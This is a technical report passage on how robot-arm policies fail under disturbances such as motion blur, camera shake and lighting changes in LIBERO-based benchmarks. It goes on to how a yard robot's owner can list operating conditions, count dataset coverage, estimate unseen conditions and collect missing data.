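All these dust and vibration tests concern sensor readings or position estimates. Measurements of how often a learned policy fails on a real robot in dust or with a vibrating camera are hard to find. Most evidence about policies comes from simulated robot arms.

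### Which disturbances cause the most failures

Many of these simulated tests build on LIBERO, a set of 40 robot-arm tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate, with 50 demonstrations of each. The leading policies succeed in more than 97% of ordinary LIBERO runs. To test robustness, researchers keep the tasks the same and change other conditions.

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven vision-language-action models under 22 disturbances, running every task five times at each of three strengths per disturbance. Including undisturbed runs, there were 93,800 simulated episodes. Success rates fell from 79–97% without disturbances to 40–63% with them, depending on the model. Averaged over the three strengths, π0.5 kept 76.8% of its normal success rate under changes in either brightness or shadow, but only 34.4% under motion blur.

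The models' weaknesses differed most clearly at the highest strength, where the blur was 15 pixels long, the camera shook by up to 8.4 degrees, and splashes of liquid covered 36% of the image.

| Model | Undisturbed | Brightness | Motion blur | Camera shake | Camera moved | Splashed lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 0.5% | 23.5% | 31.5% | 53.5% |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 42.0% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
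| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0% | 61.0% | 53.0% | 31.5% | 29.0% | 55.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5% | 65.0% | 2.0% | 25.0% | 29.5% | 26.0% |
| UniVLA | 79.0% | 45.0% | 1.0% | 27.5% | 24.5% | 9.5% |

π0.5 has the best score in ordinary conditions and under changed brightness, yet it almost always fails with strong motion blur, which makes little difference to TBD-VLA. An engineer who chose a model by its ordinary score could end up with one of the worst for a vibrating robot.

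The brightness column probably exaggerates the effect of light. π0.5's success fell from 97% to 74.0% with a slight change in brightness, then stayed nearly level at 75.0% and 74.5% as the change grew. Very light image compression, which a person would barely notice, also lowered it to 74.5%. Oddly, success rose from 75.5% with one extra object on the table to 93.0% with five. An immediate drop of more than 20 points that then stops growing suggests that something common to the disturbed runs lowered success. Against a baseline of about 75% instead of 97%, a strong change in brightness barely lowered success, but strong motion blur still eliminated nearly all of it.

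The strength of a disturbance matters as much as its type. Guo and colleagues tested π0, the predecessor of π0.5, under 17 disturbances on LIBERO. π0's success rate fell only from 96.0% to 93.7% with their version of motion blur and to 94.3% with changed lighting. It fell to 20.8% with dead pixels and to between 23.0% and 63.5% with errors added to the arm's movements, depending on the type of error. A claim that a policy tolerates blur means little unless it includes the blur length in pixels and the image size.

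### Changes to the robot itself

A loose mount or a worn part changes the robot instead of the scene. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 such changes at five levels each, using nine models and 881,500 episodes. The changes affected camera position and angle, the calibration between camera and arm, the control rate and the wear of the gripper pads, among other things. For the eight models that completed all the tests, average success was 93.2% with the normal set-up, 91.4% at the mildest level, 76.7% at the middle level and 50.9% at the highest. Moving the main camera lowered success the most, to 44.8% at the middle level.

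The models also differed in how well they handled camera errors. When the main camera turned on its mount, X-VLA succeeded in 32.9% of runs and π0.5 in 86.7%, averaged over the five levels. When the calibration between camera and arm was wrong, X-VLA succeeded in 96.8% and π0.5 in 75.1%. Cui and colleagues suggest that X-VLA tolerates calibration errors better because it outputs a target position for the hand, so it can correct any remaining error at the next step. A model that outputs small movements relative to the current position can accumulate errors.

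The two benchmarks give apparently conflicting results for false position readings, one way a disturbed sensor could affect a policy. In LIBERO-MOR, random errors with a typical size of 5 centimetres, together with errors in the hand's angle, cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to 11.5%. In LIBERO-RIG, errors of up to the same typical size left it almost unchanged at 96.4%. An additional experiment by Cui and colleagues may explain the difference. When they fed errors of 2 centimetres to the controller that moves the arm, instead of to the policy, success fell from 96.0% to 47.0%. False readings therefore seem to do most harm when they change how the robot moves. The two results would be consistent if the errors in LIBERO-MOR also reached the controller.

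### High scores under changed lighting

Results under changed lighting have improved quickly. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) created 10,030 variations of the LIBERO tasks by changing seven factors, including lighting, camera position, sensor noise and the arm's starting pose. In their first experiments, changed lighting cut the success rate of OpenVLA, an early open model, from 76.5% to 4.4%. The success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, a later version, fell only from 97.1% to 85.8%.

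Much of this difference came from a second camera on the robot's wrist. Without it, OpenVLA-OFT's success under changed lighting was 68.2%. When Fei and colleagues replaced the main camera's image with a black frame, three models that still had the wrist image succeeded in 43.0%, 43.6% and 67.3% of runs. With both images black, success was close to zero. The wrist camera is close to the object, and its view changes less with the room's lighting. This result may not apply to a yard robot, because it has no close-up view of a pedestrian and low sun may cause glare in several of its cameras at once.

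By November 2026, changed lighting caused few failures on this benchmark. In a comparison of 14 recent models in *CogACT2* (2026), success rates ranged from 94.3% to 99.6% under changed lighting, from 39.8% to 98.9% with sensor noise, and from 33.8% to 92.0% with a changed camera view. OpenWAM-α scored lowest on both noise and camera view but succeeded in 97.0% of the lighting tests. Two other evaluations of different models, in *RoboSeed* (2026) and *MambaAct* (Pham, Nguyen Le and colleagues, 2026), both measured 94.9% for lighting and between 61% and 66% for the camera view. *RoboSeed* warns that the categories are not equally difficult, so these figures don't prove that light matters less than camera position in general.

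None of these models trained on the LIBERO-Plus variations before the test. Some published models have, and according to *Leap-VLA* (2026), the benchmark's leaderboard lists them separately. But a model without such training may still have seen varied lighting in its other training data. In CogACT2's first training stage, about one in six samples was a still image with a simulated robot added and random changes to brightness, contrast, colour, noise and compression. CogACT2's 99.6% score for lighting therefore can't show that a policy copes with changes it has never seen.

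The lighting tests are also milder than they sound. LIBERO-Plus varies the colour and direction of the light, the strength of highlights and the presence of shadows, but none of these changes points the sun into the lens. In *RoboLab* (2026), another simulated benchmark, policies succeeded in 90–100% of runs even when the light intensity changed by a factor of 500, but the reported changes were again to intensity, colour and shadows. A score of 99% under changed lighting is therefore only weak evidence that a policy can handle low sun, though it is good evidence that it can handle a cloudy afternoon.

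Most of these benchmarks also set the condition before the robot starts. In a yard, the robot may turn a corner mid-drive and face the sun. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MAX*, changed conditions mid-task and compared each run with one that was identical up to that moment. Across 14 policies, the changes reduced success rates by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. Moved objects and disturbances to the camera or sensor did the most harm, while lighting changes were generally milder. The success rate of one policy, Fast-WAM, fell from 43.4% to 0.3% when sensor noise began partway through.

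### What broader training data achieve

The lighting scores suggest that a policy does not need separate training on every variation it will encounter. How far this generalises depends on the type of condition and on the rest of the training data.

*CogACT2* tests the effect of broader data on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated tasks. It compares models trained on 50 ordinary demonstrations per task with models that also had 500 demonstrations in randomised scenes, where the lighting, background, table height, extra objects and wording of the instruction varied. After training on only the ordinary demonstrations, Fast-WAM, which had no earlier training on robot data, succeeded in 77.8% of ordinary scenes but 1.9% of randomised ones. Adding the randomised demonstrations raised its success in randomised scenes to 91.8%. The CogACT2 model, which had broad earlier training, succeeded in 74.0%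 of randomised scenes without any randomised demonstrations of the tasks and 94.8% with them.

Broad earlier training seems to have replaced much of the task-specific variety, but not all of it. The larger dataset had eleven times as many demonstrations, so volume may have helped too. But volume can't explain most of Fast-WAM's improvement, because the model's success in ordinary scenes rose by only 14 points. The randomised demonstrations varied the same features as the test, so the final scores show the value of covering a condition in training, but not that a policy can handle an entirely new one.

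Adding examples of a condition to the training data does not guarantee that a policy will learn to handle it. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs with varied conditions, and the gains were uneven. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a changed camera view and from 78.6% to 89.3% with sensor noise, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a changed starting pose for the arm.

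Cui and colleagues later tested this fine-tuned model on changes to the robot's hardware. It did better than ordinary OpenVLA-OFT when the main camera was turned (86.7% against 70.1%) or moved (78.7% against 59.0%) and, to a lesser extent, when its field of view changed. For all other changes the two models were within two percentage points of each other, even when the wrist camera was displaced, which is a similar fault. In the fine-tuning data, only the main camera had been moved.

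Random variation in training can also make a policy worse. When Guo and colleagues trained a version of π0 with randomly chosen disturbances to its inputs, its success rate rose from 20.8% to 54.5% with dead pixels, but fell from 94.3% to 89.0% with changed lighting and from 93.7% to 88.7% with motion blur. The average over all 17 disturbances barely changed, from 62.6% to 61.8%.

The paper's own method, RobustVLA, raised the average to 76.6%. During training, it repeatedly estimates which input disturbance harms the policy most and trains more on that one, while requiring the policy to output the same action as for the undisturbed input. It also trains the policy against small errors in its actions, chosen to be as harmful as possible. When an external force pushed the arm, a condition not included in training, success rose only from 37.1% to 40.8%.

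Guo and colleagues compared RobustVLA with collecting more demonstrations in a small experiment on a real robot arm. They disturbed the lighting, camera images, motors and spoken instructions while the arm picked up a bowl. With 25 demonstrations, π0 succeeded in 37.5% of the disturbed runs. This rose to 60% with 50 demonstrations and 65% with 100, although with only 40 runs per figure, the rise from 60% to 65% could easily be chance. RobustVLA reached 92.5% with the original 25. More demonstrations of the task did help with conditions they did not specifically cover, but most of the gain came from the first 25 added.

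Changes in position are harder to handle than changes in appearance, at least when training contains few positions. *CogACT2* compared 12 models on LIBERO-Pro, another variant of the benchmark. After the objects had moved, the best model succeeded in 32.7% of runs, and seven models succeeded in less than 10%. Pham and colleagues had better results on a real arm, whose training included 28 arrangements of the objects for each task. π0.5 scored 100% in those arrangements. With the objects in new positions, it scored 86.5% on a pouring task and 76.9% on placing a tube, with partial credit for unfinished attempts. The variety of positions in training may explain part of the difference, but the tasks and how far the objects moved also differed.

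### Conditions in combination

A simple way to predict how well a policy will handle combined conditions, such as rain at dusk, is to assume that each condition removes a fixed share of successes. If a policy keeps 90% of its normal success rate under changed lighting and 60% with a moved camera, it should keep 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% under both.

Fei and colleagues tested this idea by applying pairs of disturbances to OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 runs for each. Write s₀₀ for the success rate without disturbances, s₁₀ and s₀₁ for the rates with one of them, s₁₁ for the rate with both, and S for the sum of the four. Their measure of the gap between prediction and result simplifies to

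Δ = (s₁₁ · s₀₀ − s₁₀ · s₀₁) / S²

This gap is zero when the simple prediction is exact and negative when the robot does worse under combined disturbances than predicted. The measured gaps were consistently negative. In the example above, success with both disturbances would be below 54% of normal, so an engineer who tested each condition separately and multiplied the results would overestimate the robot's safety.

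The model in this experiment had not trained on either disturbance, however. The yard robot's owner wants to know whether a policy that has trained on each condition separately can handle both together. RobustVLA offers some evidence. Its training objective treats disturbed inputs and disturbed actions separately, and Guo and colleagues tested it with one of each at the same time. It beat π0 by 14.5 percentage points, about the same as its 14.0-point advantage with single disturbances. The benefit of separate training therefore held when the disturbances were combined, although the combination may still have been harder than either disturbance alone.

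Actions can be harder to recombine. In a simulated test for *CogACT2*, nine models had to stack red, green and blue blocks in the order given by an instruction. Training had covered all the basic movements, but the models succeeded in only 5.8% to 14.2% of runs. A policy that ignored the instruction and always built the same stack perfectly would have scored about 17%, because there are six possible orders.

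For the yard robot, these results suggest that recording effort should depend on how a condition affects the sensor readings. Moderate changes in daylight probably need few dedicated recordings if the policy has already been trained on broad data. Low sun needs its own tests, because a good score under ordinary lighting changes doesn't show that the policy can handle saturated pixels. For a loose camera, a firmer mount and a calibration check may help more than additional data. If winter brings low sun, wet ground and a dirty lens together, the owner also has to test them together.

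## Listing the conditions and counting them in the dataset

Before deciding what to record, the yard robot's owner needs a list of the conditions the robot will meet and a count of how often each occurs in the dataset. The list starts with the operational design domain and adds conditions from hazard analysis, maintenance logs and incident reports. Counting needs as much care as listing, because a dataset can seem to contain everything on the list and still lack the drives in which someone could get hurt.

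### Writing down the operational design domain

A phrase like "daylight and moderate rain" is too vague to count. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), whose number is ISO 34503, provides a taxonomy of operating conditions for automated vehicles, in three groups:

- Scenery elements stay in one place, such as zones, junctions, road surfaces and temporary structures.
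- Environmental conditions include weather, particulates (matter suspended in the air), illumination and data connectivity.
- Dynamic elements are the other traffic and the vehicle itself.

ISO 34503 requires an objective measurement for each attribute. In its example, light rain means less than 2.5 mm an hour. The yard robot's owner could define low sun as the sun being less than 15 degrees above the horizon and within 30 degrees of the camera's direction. The direction matters because a label based on the time of day alone would also count drives with the sun behind the robot.

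Listing a broad attribute includes everything below it in the hierarchy, so an owner who writes only "rain" has declared the robot fit for all rain, including cloudbursts. Attributes can also depend on one another. For example, a vehicle may be allowed to travel at 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain.

CCAM Taxonomy's *Particulates* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, lists five classes of airborne matter: marine, mist and fog, sand and dust, smoke and pollution, and volcanic ash. Most yards can leave out volcanic ash, while a cement works might need several classes for dust. The classes come from BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), which the British standards body withdrew in March 2025. BSI (2025) now offers a free guide to applying ISO 34503 in its place.

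The 2023 edition of ISO 34503, which is still current, applies mainly to road vehicles that drive themselves within a limited domain, so owners of other robots have to extend it. Because the standard covers the vehicle's internal state only in an informative annex, the yard robot's list needs its own lines for a loose camera mount, a dirty lens and an ageing battery. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) adds a "process" category for changes that come with the work, such as harvesting or meeting lodged (fallen) grain. A yard robot that also swept the ground would need something similar, because it would raise its own dust.

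ISO acknowledges that no practical definition will cover every attribute or event where a vehicle operates. The taxonomy supplies only the attributes, so the owner has to choose which values to allow. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) represents an operational domain as a set of combinations, each with one value per attribute. A count of the dataset likewise needs to give the number of examples for each combination.

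### Adding conditions that could cause a failure

A taxonomy of surroundings doesn't show which of them make the robot dangerous. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers hazards that arise when no component has broken but the system's specification or performance is inadequate for the situation. A typical example is a working camera that saturates in low sun.

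Under ISO 21448, engineers look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that turn an inadequacy in the system into hazardous behaviour. They examine the sensors and actuators, the planning algorithms, and reasonably foreseeable misuse. For a yard robot, triggering conditions might include a parcel stacked so high that it blocks the lidar, or a person crouching behind a pallet.

A separate series of standards, ISO 26262, covers component faults, so an analysis under ISO 21448 alone could leave out failing hardware. Maintenance logs help identify these faults. If technicians tightened the camera bracket three times last winter, a loose bracket goes on the list, and the repair dates show which recordings may have been made while it was loose. Incident reports can add conditions that analysts didn't think of, such as sun glare off wet tarmac at door 4 that led an operator to press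 the emergency stop.

ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four classes by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone knows about them. The yard robot could have examples of all four.

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazardous** | The robot misses people in low sun, as tests have shown | Steam from a drain would hide a person, but nobody has seen this happen |
| **Not hazardous** | The robot slows correctly in light rain | The robot would cope with hail, but nobody has tried it |

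*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains that the aim is to shrink the set of unknown hazardous scenarios. (SOTIF abbreviates the standard's title.) Once the steam is discovered, it becomes a known hazard, and engineers can record it, change the robot or exclude that part of the yard. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes how this continues after deployment, when problems found in operation feed back into the analysis. The list is therefore never final. The standard suggests 16 methods for judging the remaining risk but sets no limit on the number or probability of hazardous scenarios, so the owner has to set and defend one.

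The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 remains in force but is being revised. The German standards body DIN, on its *Road vehicles* project page, dates the start of the revision to 14 October 2025, and ISO began a working-draft study on 3 July 2026. The standard covers series-production road vehicles, so the owner of a yard robot would be applying its method outside its scope.

### Combining the conditions

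Suppose the owner's list reduces to four factors with a few levels each.

| Factor | Levels | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Light | High sun, overcast, low sun, dusk, floodlit night | 5 |
| Airborne matter | Clear air, mist, dust, smoke | 4 |
| Vibration | Slight, moderate, strong | 3 |
| Floor | Dry tarmac, wet tarmac, gravel, ice | 4 |

A cell is a combination of one level from each factor, which gives 5 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 240 cells. Some may never occur at a given site, such as ice under a high summer sun. The owner can remove these but should write down why, since people may otherwise remove a cell just because it is inconvenient to record.

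Counting each level separately would hide most of the gaps. Five drives are enough to include all 16 levels, so the dataset could include every level and still have 235 empty cells.

Pairwise coverage is a stricter check, which software testers also use. It requires every pair of levels from different factors to occur together at least once. The six pairings of factors give 20 + 15 + 20 + 12 + 16 + 12 = 95 pairs of levels. Each drive contains six of these pairs, so the five drives that included every level would cover at most 30 of the 95.

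Covering all 95 pairs takes at least 20 drives, because light and airborne matter alone form 5 × 4 = 20 pairs and each drive can show only one of them. In this example, 20 well-chosen drives are also enough, far fewer than 240.

In a set of 20 drives that covers every pair of conditions, low sun and dust occur together only once, with one level of vibration on one kind of floor. If the robot fails only when low sun, dust and strong vibration coincide, the set may well miss the failure. There are 248 possible triples, and 20 drives can contain at most 80 of them. Covering all 248 would take at least 80 drives. A missing pair is therefore good evidence of a gap, but covering every pair is weak evidence that the data are adequate, especially since one drive per pair is very little to learn from.

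### Marking the critical cells

The owner can't fill all 240 cells equally well, so the next step is to identify the ones where failure could injure someone. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, give a screening formula for the risk R of a hazard:

R = exposure × P(hazardous event during exposure) × P(the person cannot avoid harm) × severity

Suppose a person is in the robot's path during low sun in 0.2% of drives, the robot fails to stop in 30% of those cases, and the person can't get out of the way in 10% of those failures. The robot would then hit someone in 0.006% of drives, or about one in 17,000. At 250 drives a day, that is about one person every 67 days. Low sun therefore belongs among the critical conditions even though it is rare.

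The factors in this formula have to be probabilities. Yang and colleagues warn that multiplying ranks, such as a 4 for exposure and a 2 for avoidability, does not produce a probability. For a condition the robot has rarely encountered, the chance of failure is usually the hardest factor to estimate, so the owner may have to assume a high value until tests justify a lower one.

The factors should also include whether people are nearby. Yang and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital robot whose critical cell combines night-time lighting, a wet floor, a crowded corridor and a wheelchair user. A hundred thousand daytime runs through empty corridors would add nothing to that cell. Adding "people nearby" or "nobody nearby" to the yard robot's factors doubles the number of cells to 480, but lets the owner concentrate on the half with people nearby.

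### Scoring the dataset

Yang and colleagues then score the dataset in two ways. Let n_s be the number of independent episodes in cell s, where an episode is one complete run, such as a delivery. Let m_s be the minimum number required and w_s a weight for the cell's importance. 1[n_s ≥ m_s] equals 1 if the cell has enough episodes and 0 otherwise.

Coverage = Σ w_s · 1[n_s ≥ m_s] / Σ w_s

Gate = the minimum of 1[n_s ≥ m_s] over all critical cells

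The coverage score shows overall progress. The gate is 1 only if every critical cell has enough episodes, and the dataset must not advance to the next stage of development until the gate is 1.

The coverage score and the gate can give very different results. Suppose ten of the original 240 cells are critical and have a weight of 5 each, while the other 230 have a weight of 1. If the dataset has enough episodes in every cell except one critical one, the coverage score is 275/280, or 98%, but the gate is zero. A manager who saw only the score might approve the dataset even though it had no usable recordings of people in low sun.

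Yang and colleagues want teams to fix the weights in advance, based on expected exposure and severity, and to justify each minimum with a confidence interval or a bound on rare failures. Those statistics show how much evidence a test provides, not how many examples a policy needs to learn a condition, which depends on the model, its earlier training and how much the examples vary. An owner who sets the minimum at 30 episodes has to test the policy to find out whether 30 were enough. Yang and colleagues likewise say that adequate counts do not show that a policy is safe.

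The choice of levels can also distort both measures. If "low sun" and "high sun" were a single level called "sunny", thousands of summer drives would fill its cells, and the gate would open with no winter afternoons in the data. The levels should separate conditions that affect the sensors differently, even if they look alike in a weather report.

### Counting episodes instead of frames

A two-minute drive into low sun counts as one episode, even though it produces 3,600 frames at 30 images a second. All the frames show the same sun, the same lens and much the same people, so counting them individually would make the condition look better covered than it is.

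The problem affects public datasets too. In *The Long Tail of Autonomous Driving*, Mostipak counted 493,322 car annotations and 49 ambulance annotations in nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset. The imbalance is probably worse than it looks from these counts. nuScenes has labels for two moments a second in scenes of about 20 seconds, so one ambulance in view for a whole scene receives about 40 annotations, and the 49 could come from as few as two encounters. Mostipak works for Voxel51, which sells software for searching datasets, but anyone can repeat the count on the public data.

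Even separate episodes may not be independent. If an operator records 20 drives in one afternoon, they share the same light, calibration and dirt on the lens. Yang and colleagues use a standard correction from survey sampling, which they apply to test runs, to estimate how many independent runs a set is worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of runs, m is the number in each session, and ρ is the correlation between runs in the same session, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 300 runs in 15 sessions of 20 and ρ = 0.1, the effective number of runs is 300/2.9, or about 103. If the operator spread the same 300 runs over 60 sessions of five, the effective number would be about 214. As ρ approaches 1, the effective number approaches the number of sessions.

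The formula measures statistical evidence, and a policy's learning won't necessarily follow it exactly. It still suggests that the owner should record a few drives on each of many days rather than many drives on a few days. Yang and colleagues also advise counting real and synthetic episodes separately, and splitting data between training and testing by site, period and robot. If neighbouring frames from one drive end up in both sets, the test measures how well the policy has memorised its training data.

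### Finding examples that nobody labelled

Most recordings have no labels for dust or glare, so a zero in the table may only mean that nobody has checked. The log already contains the data needed to identify some conditions. The sun's position relative to the robot can be calculated from the time, the place and the robot's heading, and the inertial sensor records vibration. A rain gauge on the warehouse roof could add rainfall data.

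Finding other conditions requires searching the images. In embedding search, a neural network converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. A matching network converts a written query, such as "dust cloud in front of a forklift", into a list of the same length. The program ranks the images by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and the query's, and a person checks the highest-ranked ones. The query can also be an example image. The network processes each image in the dataset only once, so later searches are fast.

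For *SearchAD*, Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues (2026) combined 423,798 frames from 11 driving datasets and had people inspect every one for 90 rare classes, such as firefighters, wheelchairs and fog. The work took eight months and over 7,000 hours, at more than a minute per image, so few teams could do the same with their own data.

The frames contained very few examples of many classes. The 30 rarest each appeared in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 images with public labels, and some in fewer than 50. Donkeys appeared in nine, according to Mostipak. Larger classes can still lack variety. For caravan trailers, 76% of the training images came from just one of the 11 datasets.

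The searches found only a small part of what people had found. The best method without extra training, NARADIO, had a mean R-precision of 17.9%, so for a class with 100 relevant images, the first 100 results would typically include about 18 of them. Written queries worked better than example images. Training one model, BLIP2, on the labelled data raised its mean average precision, a score for the whole ranking, from 9.1% to 12.1%.

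Small objects were the hardest to find. BLIP2 scored 13.5% on the largest third of objects and 1.5% on the smallest third. Distant people, whom a robot most needs to detect early, are therefore among the most likely to be missing from the results. Confusing one condition with another also makes the counts wrong. Embacher and colleagues found that NARADIO misidentified dirty windscreens as fog. If the same happened in the yard, the owner would record the wrong remedy for a lens that needs cleaning.

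*SearchAD* mainly audits objects. Of its 90 classes, only fog, snow and tunnels describe the wider surroundings, and none concerns glare, dust or vibration. Its results for scenes are somewhat better. NACLIP, which ranked second overall, had a mean average precision of 26.0% on scenes, while NARADIO had 15.4%, so overall rank is a poor basis for the owner's choice of search method.

A search can find examples of a condition but can't rule out others it missed, so the owner should then have someone check a random sample of the drives it did not return. If none of 1,000 sampled drives contains low sun, the true share among the drives not returned could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 30 in every 10,000.

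Auditors of indoor robot-arm data also have to count conditions, including lighting, camera position and site. The survey by Ye and colleagues doesn't record lighting, so an auditor would have to work out that count from images, dates and site records.

### How selection shapes a dataset of rare events

A dataset of rare events can also have gaps, depending on how its makers chose the events. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a dataset, with 20,000 clips of 20 seconds each from vehicles of Motional, a self-driving company. According to Kannan (2026), in *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning*, the clips total 105 hours and came from 10,000 hours of human driving.

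To select rare scenarios, engineers first filtered the driving logs, leaving more than 100,000 candidate clips of 30 seconds each. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a vision-language model, then scored each clip's difficulty from 1 to 10 based on the front-camera video. Human experts reviewed the clips that scored 5 or more and confirmed 81.7% of them as valid rare scenarios.

That 81.7% measures how often the model was right about the clips it passed on. The experts did not see the clips it rejected, so the figure does not cover them. If glare hid a pedestrian from the front camera, the model might have scored the clip as ordinary driving, and the dataset would have lost the kind of example that the yard robot needs.

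Huang and colleagues also kept a clip only if the unusual element clearly changed how the vehicle drove, for example by making it brake or change lanes. This rule suits their study of driving decisions, but an audit of conditions that used it would miss drives in which the car passed through fog or low sun at its normal speed. Some of those drives may have been dangerous because the driver should have slowed down.

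Most of the clips that passed are only moderately difficult. On the final difficulty scale, 81.3% scored 5 or 6, 18.3% scored 7 or 8, and 0.4% (about 80 clips) scored 9 or 10. The highest range covers imminent collisions and highly unusual hazards. Work zones make up a large share of the dataset.

A category's count can look complete even when some of its conditions are missing from the dataset. "Limited visibility or perception degradation", for example, includes fog, heavy rain, glare, night, tunnels, strong shadows, hidden junctions and spray on the sensors, but a thousand clips in this category could all come from night driving. The yard robot's owner would have to count the glare clips separately before relying on the total.

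### Estimating what nobody listed

The list can't include conditions that nobody has thought of, but the dataset offers a way to estimate how often they will occur. The Good–Turing rule, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, uses the number of types that have occurred exactly once:

P(next episode is of a new type) ≈ N₁ / N

The fraction N₁/N estimates the chance that the next episode is of a new type, where N is the number of episodes and N₁ is the number of types seen once. Suppose annotators assign each of 10,000 episodes to a condition type, creating a new type whenever none fits, and 40 types occur exactly once. The estimated chance is then 40/10,000, or 0.4%. At 250 deliveries a day, a robot fleet would meet about one new type every day.

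The rule works because an episode picked at random from the 10,000 has a type missing from the other 9,999 only if that type occurred once. Forty episodes have such a type, so the probability is 40/10,000. The next delivery relates to the existing data in almost the same way, so the probability that its type is new is about the same.

The owner also needs to know about conditions that the dataset contains but barely covers. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to types with fewer examples than a chosen minimum. Under the Good–Turing rule, the chance that the next episode is of a type seen fewer than five times is about (N₁ + 2N₂ + 3N₃ + 4N₄ + 5N₅)/N, where N₂ is the number of types seen twice, and so on. If N₁ to N₅ are 40, 25, 15, 10 and 8, the chance is 215/10,000, or 2.15%, which is more than five times the chance of meeting a new type.

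The estimate depends on several assumptions that robot data often violate, most importantly that future episodes come from the same mixture of conditions as past ones. If all 10,000 drives took place between April and June, the 0.4% estimate applies to another drive in those months and could be far too low for December.

Repeated recordings can also push the estimate down. If each dust cloud lasts through five consecutive drives, its type is counted five times and drops out of N₁, even though the dust came only once. Counting frames makes this much worse, because hardly any condition lasts for exactly one frame. N₁ would then be close to zero, and the dataset would appear to have no conditions left to find. The rule is also unsuitable for a curated collection such as *nuReasoning*, because the selection has changed the natural frequencies.

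Annotators can count only the differences they notice. If a loose camera mount leaves no visible trace, they won't record it as a type, so it can't raise the estimate. The estimate also counts every new type equally, regardless of the potential harm, so an unfamiliar brand of trailer adds as much as a child on a scooter.

The same estimate can fit very different tails. If the missing 0.4% consists of 40 types that each occur once in 10,000 drives, another 10,000 drives would reduce the missing share to about 0.15%. If it consists of 4,000 types that each occur once in a million drives, another 10,000 would find about 40 of them and reduce the share only to 0.396%. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that with such a heavy tail, finding enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios may be too expensive for a developer, even when all the evidence about known hazards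 looks good. The owner can check for such a tail by recalculating the estimate after every few thousand new drives. If the estimate barely falls, most of the remaining conditions are too rare to find by ordinary driving.

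## Collecting real data in the missing conditions

When the yard robot's owner counts the episodes in the dataset, some cells on the list will turn out to have too few. The owner can fill them with real examples in four ways: searching existing recordings, having deployed robots save unusual moments, staging the condition, and keeping the corrections that operators make while the robot works. Most owners will need more than one of these methods, because a method that easily finds examples of low sun may never find a loose camera mount.

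### Searching stored recordings

Existing recordings are the cheapest source because someone has already paid for them. An audit searches them for conditions on a list, while Mobileye's tool Meteor starts from a mistake the driving model has made.

Meteor needs an index, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe as covering millions of hours of driving. A vision-language model writes about 120 words on each clip, scores its visibility, rarity and complexity, and labels its weather, lighting and type of road. The index also holds embeddings of clips, frames and individual objects. The search then has six steps:

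1. Meteor takes a training example that the current model gets wrong and judges whether the error is likely to recur or comes from one odd frame.
2. It proposes a cause in words. In one case, the model seemed to need a visible head, torso and legs, so it underrated people who were partly hidden or wore bulky clothing.
3. It writes search queries that fit this hypothesis, such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood".
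4. It runs the queries, re-ranks the results and keeps the most informative ones.
5. It runs the driving model on these examples to check that the failure repeats, and accepts the hypothesis if their average loss is clearly high.
6. It passes the examples to the training program as a focused training set. If there are too few, a generative model produces more.

The check in step 5 shows that a group of scenes is hard for the model, but not that the proposed cause is correct. People whose legs are out of sight are often also far away or behind something, and either could explain the errors. A fairer test would compare people at the same distance and equally hidden, some with visible legs and some without. The extra examples could help training even if the proposed cause is wrong, but the cause matters to an engineer deciding whether to move a camera.

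Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) reports daily uploads from more than 8 million vehicles, a supply that no maker of yard robots has. According to Mobileye, Meteor excludes "black swans", combinations of rare conditions so unlikely to recur that training on them is unrealistic. This is a sensible use of training effort, but the vehicles will still meet such combinations. Mobileye's account reports no measured safety gain from Meteor.

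### Triggers in a deployed fleet

A robot can't upload everything it records. If each image takes up 100 kilobytes, the yard robot's camera produces about 86 gigabytes in an eight-hour day. A trigger is a piece of software on the robot that decides which moments to keep. Reis, Henle and colleagues (2026), in *From Big Data to Fast Data*, distinguish several types, and each has its own blind spot:

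- A rule-based trigger applies a threshold to raw signals. The yard robot could save a clip whenever the sun's position meets the owner's definition of low sun, or whenever vertical acceleration exceeds a limit. It finds only what an engineer has anticipated.
- A semantic trigger uses a neural network to look for a described object or scene, such as a dust cloud. If glare blinds this network as well as the robot's own perception model, it won't save the clip.
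- An error-based trigger looks for a difference between expected and actual behaviour. In shadow mode, for example, a second model runs without controlling the robot, and the software saves the moments when the two disagree. If both models miss the same pedestrian, they agree and the software saves nothing.
- A dataset-specific trigger compares each moment with the existing dataset and gives it a score, for instance for how much it differs from anything already stored. It can find conditions that nobody listed, but it also responds to harmless novelties such as a trailer in an unfamiliar colour.

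The list of missing conditions changes as the dataset grows, so the triggers have to change too. *A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection* (2026) proposes using a language model to turn plain-language requests into triggers that run on the vehicle's limited hardware. A site manager could then ask for "forklifts behind dust" without writing code.

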